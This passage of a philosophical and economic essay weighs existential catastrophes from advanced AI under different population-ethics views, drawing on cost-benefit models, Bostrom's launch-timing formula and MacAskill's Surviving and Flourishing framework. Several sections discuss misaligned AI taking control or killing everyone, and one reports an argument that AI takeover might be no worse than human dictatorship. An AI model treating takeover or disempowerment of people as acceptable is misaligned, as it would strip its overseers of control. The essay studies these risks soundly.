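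A defender has to choose the condition carefully, though. If the extra value disappears as soon as total welfare falls below zero, one person's headache could eliminate 500 billion units. She could avoid this by letting the extra value grow gradually as people's lives improve, but she would then have to say at what level of welfare it begins to grow, which again requires her to set a zero point.

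There is also some doubt about what has the extra value. Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways without agreeing on its meaning. If it means our biological species, humanity would end once our descendants had slowly evolved into something else, even if they kept our languages and music. If it means a civilization, humanity could end while billions of humans were still alive.

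## Catastrophes from advanced AI

People could also disagree about whether humanity had ended if machines took its place. Writers on AI risk worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and especially about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers never intended. Such systems might kill everyone, or they might take control but leave people alive. The systems might also have lives of their own that go well or badly.

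### Four outcomes and their baselines

Suppose again that, if all goes well, 100 billion people will live after us with a lifetime welfare of 50 each. Four outcomes could take the place of that future:

- Everyone dies, and nothing that comes afterwards has any welfare. We are then comparing an inhabited future with an empty one, so the answer depends on the critical level and on whether missing good lives are a loss at all.
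- People die out, but AI systems with welfare live on. Both futures have inhabitants, and if there are equally many, the critical level cancels out. The hard part is deciding whether AI systems have any welfare, because if they don't, the future is empty after all.
- People survive, but AI systems decide what happens to them. What matters then is how good those people's lives are. A hedonist would ask only how the lives feel, while on Vinding's list of objective goods, being controlled by others makes a life worse in itself.
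- Vast numbers of people or AI systems live in misery. This is worse than the good future on almost any view, but we also need to compare it with extinction, since preventing extinction could make it more likely. Whether extinction would be better *for* the miserable beings depends on comparativism.

The table compares each outcome with the good human future. It assumes 100 billion beings in every inhabited future, with a welfare of 50 for AI successors, 20 for people without control, and −20 for the miserable. The numbers are in billions of units, and only the first row counts people alive now.

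| View | Extinction, nothing after | AI successors | Humans without control | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | bad, because they die | equally bad if they die | bad if their own lives get worse | bad if they are among the victims |
| Total view | loss of 5,000 | no loss | loss of 3,000 | loss of 7,000 |
| Critical level of 60 | gain of 1,000 | no loss | loss of 3,000 | loss of 7,000 |
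| Thomas's asymmetry | neither | no loss | loss of 3,000 | loss of 7,000 |
| Minimalism | no loss, and a gain if it prevents suffering | depends on who suffers less | worse if people suffer more | much worse |
| Frick's final value of humanity | loss | loss, unless the successors count as humanity | humanity survives | no verdict on the suffering itself |

People disagree most about extinction, the outcome that gets the most attention. But if extinction kills eight billion people, most of these views add a further loss of about 160 billion units.

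### How likely are these outcomes?

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the risk from past frequencies, and the published figures are mostly personal judgements. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over a century at 10%, multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, say their own estimate is close to Ord's. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, from AI or any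 other cause.

We can't average these figures because they cover different events and periods. Shulman and Thornley also mention that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. But the case for prevention may not need precise figures, since much of it would hold even if the probabilities were far lower.

### What should people alive now pay?

Shulman and Thornley apply the method that US agencies use for road safety. The agencies estimate what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying slightly, and use this to put a value on saving one life on average. The method compares longer and shorter lives of the same people, so it avoids the question of whether existing is better than never existing. The calculation covers AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together:

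1. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
2. They assume that a ten-year programme lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On average, this saves about 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
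4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion, so its benefits exceed its costs even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

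The weak point is the assumption about how well the programme works. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This figure is a guess, though the programme would still break even for living Americans if it lowered the risk by just under 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.1. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one chance in 50,000.

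Jones, an economist at Stanford, looks at AI alone and asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk. His model has a single moment of danger, ten years away. In the baseline case:

- The risk of extinction is 1% if society spends nothing.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.

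Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, society should still spend 8.3% a year. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

These shares are surprisingly large, but spending isn't always worthwhile in the model. It is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is more than 1: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of the lives at stake measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is roughly 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Jones ran ten million simulations with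 different assumptions. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Doubting that money can buy safety is therefore a better objection to the argument than thinking the risk is small.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even with probabilities in line with those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which are at the very bottom of the range of expert estimates. That payment would remove the risk with certainty, whereas the spending in Jones's model buys a partial and uncertain reduction.

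These calculations leave a lot out. A takeover that killed nobody would not count in Shulman and Thornley's figures, even if people lost all control over their lives. Jones assumes that AI will be built, so he doesn't count what people would lose if safety measures delayed its benefits.

### Does counting future people lead to too much?

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out partly because they think counting them fully would "overshoot". If the non-existence of future generations is an overwhelming loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not accept such sacrifices, which might include cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization.

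A longtermist could answer that even an enormous loss doesn't entitle a government to demand whatever sacrifice would prevent it. But Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on the interests of present people would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because safety measures partly duplicate one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts spreading and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer research would halve the first probability and early detection the second, either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

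Jones's results offer some support. When he adds a future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice an average American's remaining life, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. But the remaining risk falls only from 0.67% to 0.56%, so the extra spending removes a third as much risk as the original spending did. This depends on Jones's assumption that half the risk cannot be removed. If expensive measures could remove that half too, caring about future people would make a much bigger difference.

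Shulman and Thornley make an exception for measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where a few survivors could start again. They suggest that governments should fund these to the extent that citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

### Is it better to wait?

Delaying AI to prevent a catastrophe has a drawback that vaccinating a town does not, because it might also delay cures for disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence with never building it, and counts only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures that would save some of them. Bostrom therefore likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

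Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it is launched successfully, because everyone would then keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would give people an average of only 60 more years, the threshold falls to 33%.

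Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let p be the risk today, r the continuous rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). The best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105. The best wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. At a starting risk of 5%, it is best to launch immediately. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, valuing later years less, at a discount rate of 3%, lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years.

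He would put any pause after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before it is fully deployed, because researchers could then test the system itself. He warns that a badly designed pause could shift development towards less careful countries or become a permanent ban. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The 97% figure shows the limits of judging a launch by life expectancy alone. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected *fraction* of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years would therefore give the same life expectancy as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would find the first acceptable, and Parfit thought that killing everyone was very much worse than killing nearly everyone. Bostrom's later models give less weight to extra years in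 an already long life, which favours caution, but under them the best choice is still often to launch within a few years.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. Many people care about future generations and would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy strengthens this objection, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation would raise her life expectancy. Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for publishing the analysis of present people first and leaving future people for later work that may never appear. Bostrom states this limitation clearly, but a policymaker who read only the waiting times could easily miss how much they depend on leaving out future people.

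Other models suggest that how much risk to accept depends heavily on which options are considered. Jones earlier modelled how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, Houlden (2024) extends that model to allow for a pause and for growth without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept even higher risks.

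### When future people change the answer

To see where the disagreement about future lives matters, suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, who would otherwise live another 40 years on average.

If a safety programme lowers the risk to 9% without any delay, and AI doesn't extend lives, each person gains 1% of 40 years, or about five months. If AI would extend their lives to 1,400 years, each gains 14 years. People alive today therefore have good reason to pay for the programme, and they should pay more the longer they expect AI to extend their lives.

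Now suppose the only way to lower the risk to 9% is to wait a year, during which one person in forty dies. The table shows how many years of life each person can expect.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launch now | Launch in a year | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 36.0 | 36.5 | +0.5 |
| 60 years | 54.0 | 54.2 | +0.2 |
| 1,400 years | 1,260 | 1,243 | −17 |

People alive today would gain slightly from waiting if AI extended lives only modestly, but they would lose about 17 years of life each, or 136 billion years in total, if it extended lives enormously.

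Counting future people can reverse this last result. Suppose that they too would live 1,400 years, and that they lose nothing from a year's delay. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point then adds an average of 14 years for each person who might live. Waiting becomes the better choice once we give full weight to about ten billion future people. With 100 billion of them, the gain is 1,400 billion years, ten times what present people lose. But on the intuition of neutrality, adding these future lives has no value in itself, so waiting is still a mistake.

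The better we expect future lives to be, the less the exact critical level matters, unless it has no upper limit. If each year is worth half a unit, a life of 1,400 years has a welfare of 700, and a critical level of 60 subtracts less than a tenth of that. In the earlier case of ordinary lives with a welfare of 50, the same critical level made extinction a gain.

### Surviving and flourishing

Future people might survive and still have far less than they could have had. MacAskill separates the chance that we avoid futures of roughly zero value, which he calls Surviving, from the quality of the future if we do, which he calls Flourishing. To illustrate, he gives Surviving a probability of 80% and assumes that a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one:

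- Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best future.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%.

The second is 36 times as large. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival. MacAskill's suggestions include preventing a few people from concentrating power, giving AI good and reflective values as well as making it accept correction, and deciding what rights digital beings should have.

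MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that we may not know how to improve the distant future. Working on a problem that is 36 times as large can still be a worse use of money if we can hardly do anything about it. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He also acknowledges that special obligations to people alive today generally favour working on survival.

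His percentages also depend on which level of welfare counts as zero. Suppose the surviving future contains 100 billion people at a welfare of 50, and the best future contains the same number at 500. At a critical level of 0, the first is worth 10% of the second. At a critical level of 40, it is worth 10/460, or about 2%, and Flourishing becomes about 180 times as large a problem as Surviving. So if the best future is better because people's lives are better, people who doubt that adding lives makes the world better have more reason to work on Flourishing. If it is better mainly because it contains more people, most of that gain also disappears under the intuition of neutrality.

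MacAskill treats extinction and permanent disempowerment by AI as about equally worthless. That makes sense if both fall vastly short of the best future. But people who would live reasonably happy lives under AI control have a lot to lose from extinction, which is hard to see on a scale that puts both outcomes near zero.

### If AI systems inherit the future

A takeover might also leave behind AI systems that enjoy their lives. A total utilitarian values a good life equally whether it belongs to a human or a machine. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment work, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, may therefore be neutral by utilitarian standards. Such work would clearly be beneficial if it made future beings more likely to be conscious, but the post argues that this effect needs evidence.

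That is a fair challenge to anyone who cares only about total long-run welfare. Alignment would still matter, because a violent takeover would kill eight billion people. Conscious AI systems also might not create as much welfare as people would. A system that took over to pursue some unrelated goal might have little reason to create more happy minds, though people might not use the future well either.

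*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than humans do, because developers reward good behaviour in training far more than evolution or a human upbringing does. But it adds that we have to consider only the AI systems and people that would actually seize power. Those systems may be much worse than the average one, and would-be dictators are not typical people either. If the realistic alternative to an AI takeover is a human dictatorship, we have to measure the loss against that dictatorship rather than against a free and flourishing human future.

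The number of AI successors could matter as much as their motives. If the inhabitants of Clifton's dystopia, a thousand billion beings at a welfare of 10, were AI successors, their future would again be better than the good human one on the total view. At any critical level above about 5.6, the human future would be better. People who reject the repugnant conclusion have little reason to welcome such successors merely because there are so many.

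### Suffering that averages hide

MacAskill's series is mostly about making good futures better, but he says that preventing astronomical amounts of suffering might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on what we can do about it. Such suffering is easy to miss in an average. His 10% average for surviving futures could mean that all of them are mediocre. It could also come from a 90% chance of a future worth 20% of the best one and a 10% chance of a future worth −80%, since 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. Replacing the terrible futures with ones worth 20% would then raise the average from 10% to 20%. With an 80% chance of survival, that would add 0.8 × 10 = 8% of the best future's value, four times as much as removing every risk to survival.

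On this second description, preventing extinction also means accepting a one-in-ten chance of something far worse. People who hold the total view accept that risk. Minimalists and people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes may not, but all three groups can agree on making the terrible futures less likely.

The victims of a catastrophe could be the AI systems themselves. Suppose people keep control and use 100 billion AI systems, and there is a one-in-ten chance that these systems are conscious and have a welfare of −20 each. At a critical level of 0, their expected welfare is −200 billion units, a larger loss than the 160 billion that people alive today would suffer if everyone died. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone worried about suffering has to consider the welfare of AI systems as well as whether humans will stay in control.
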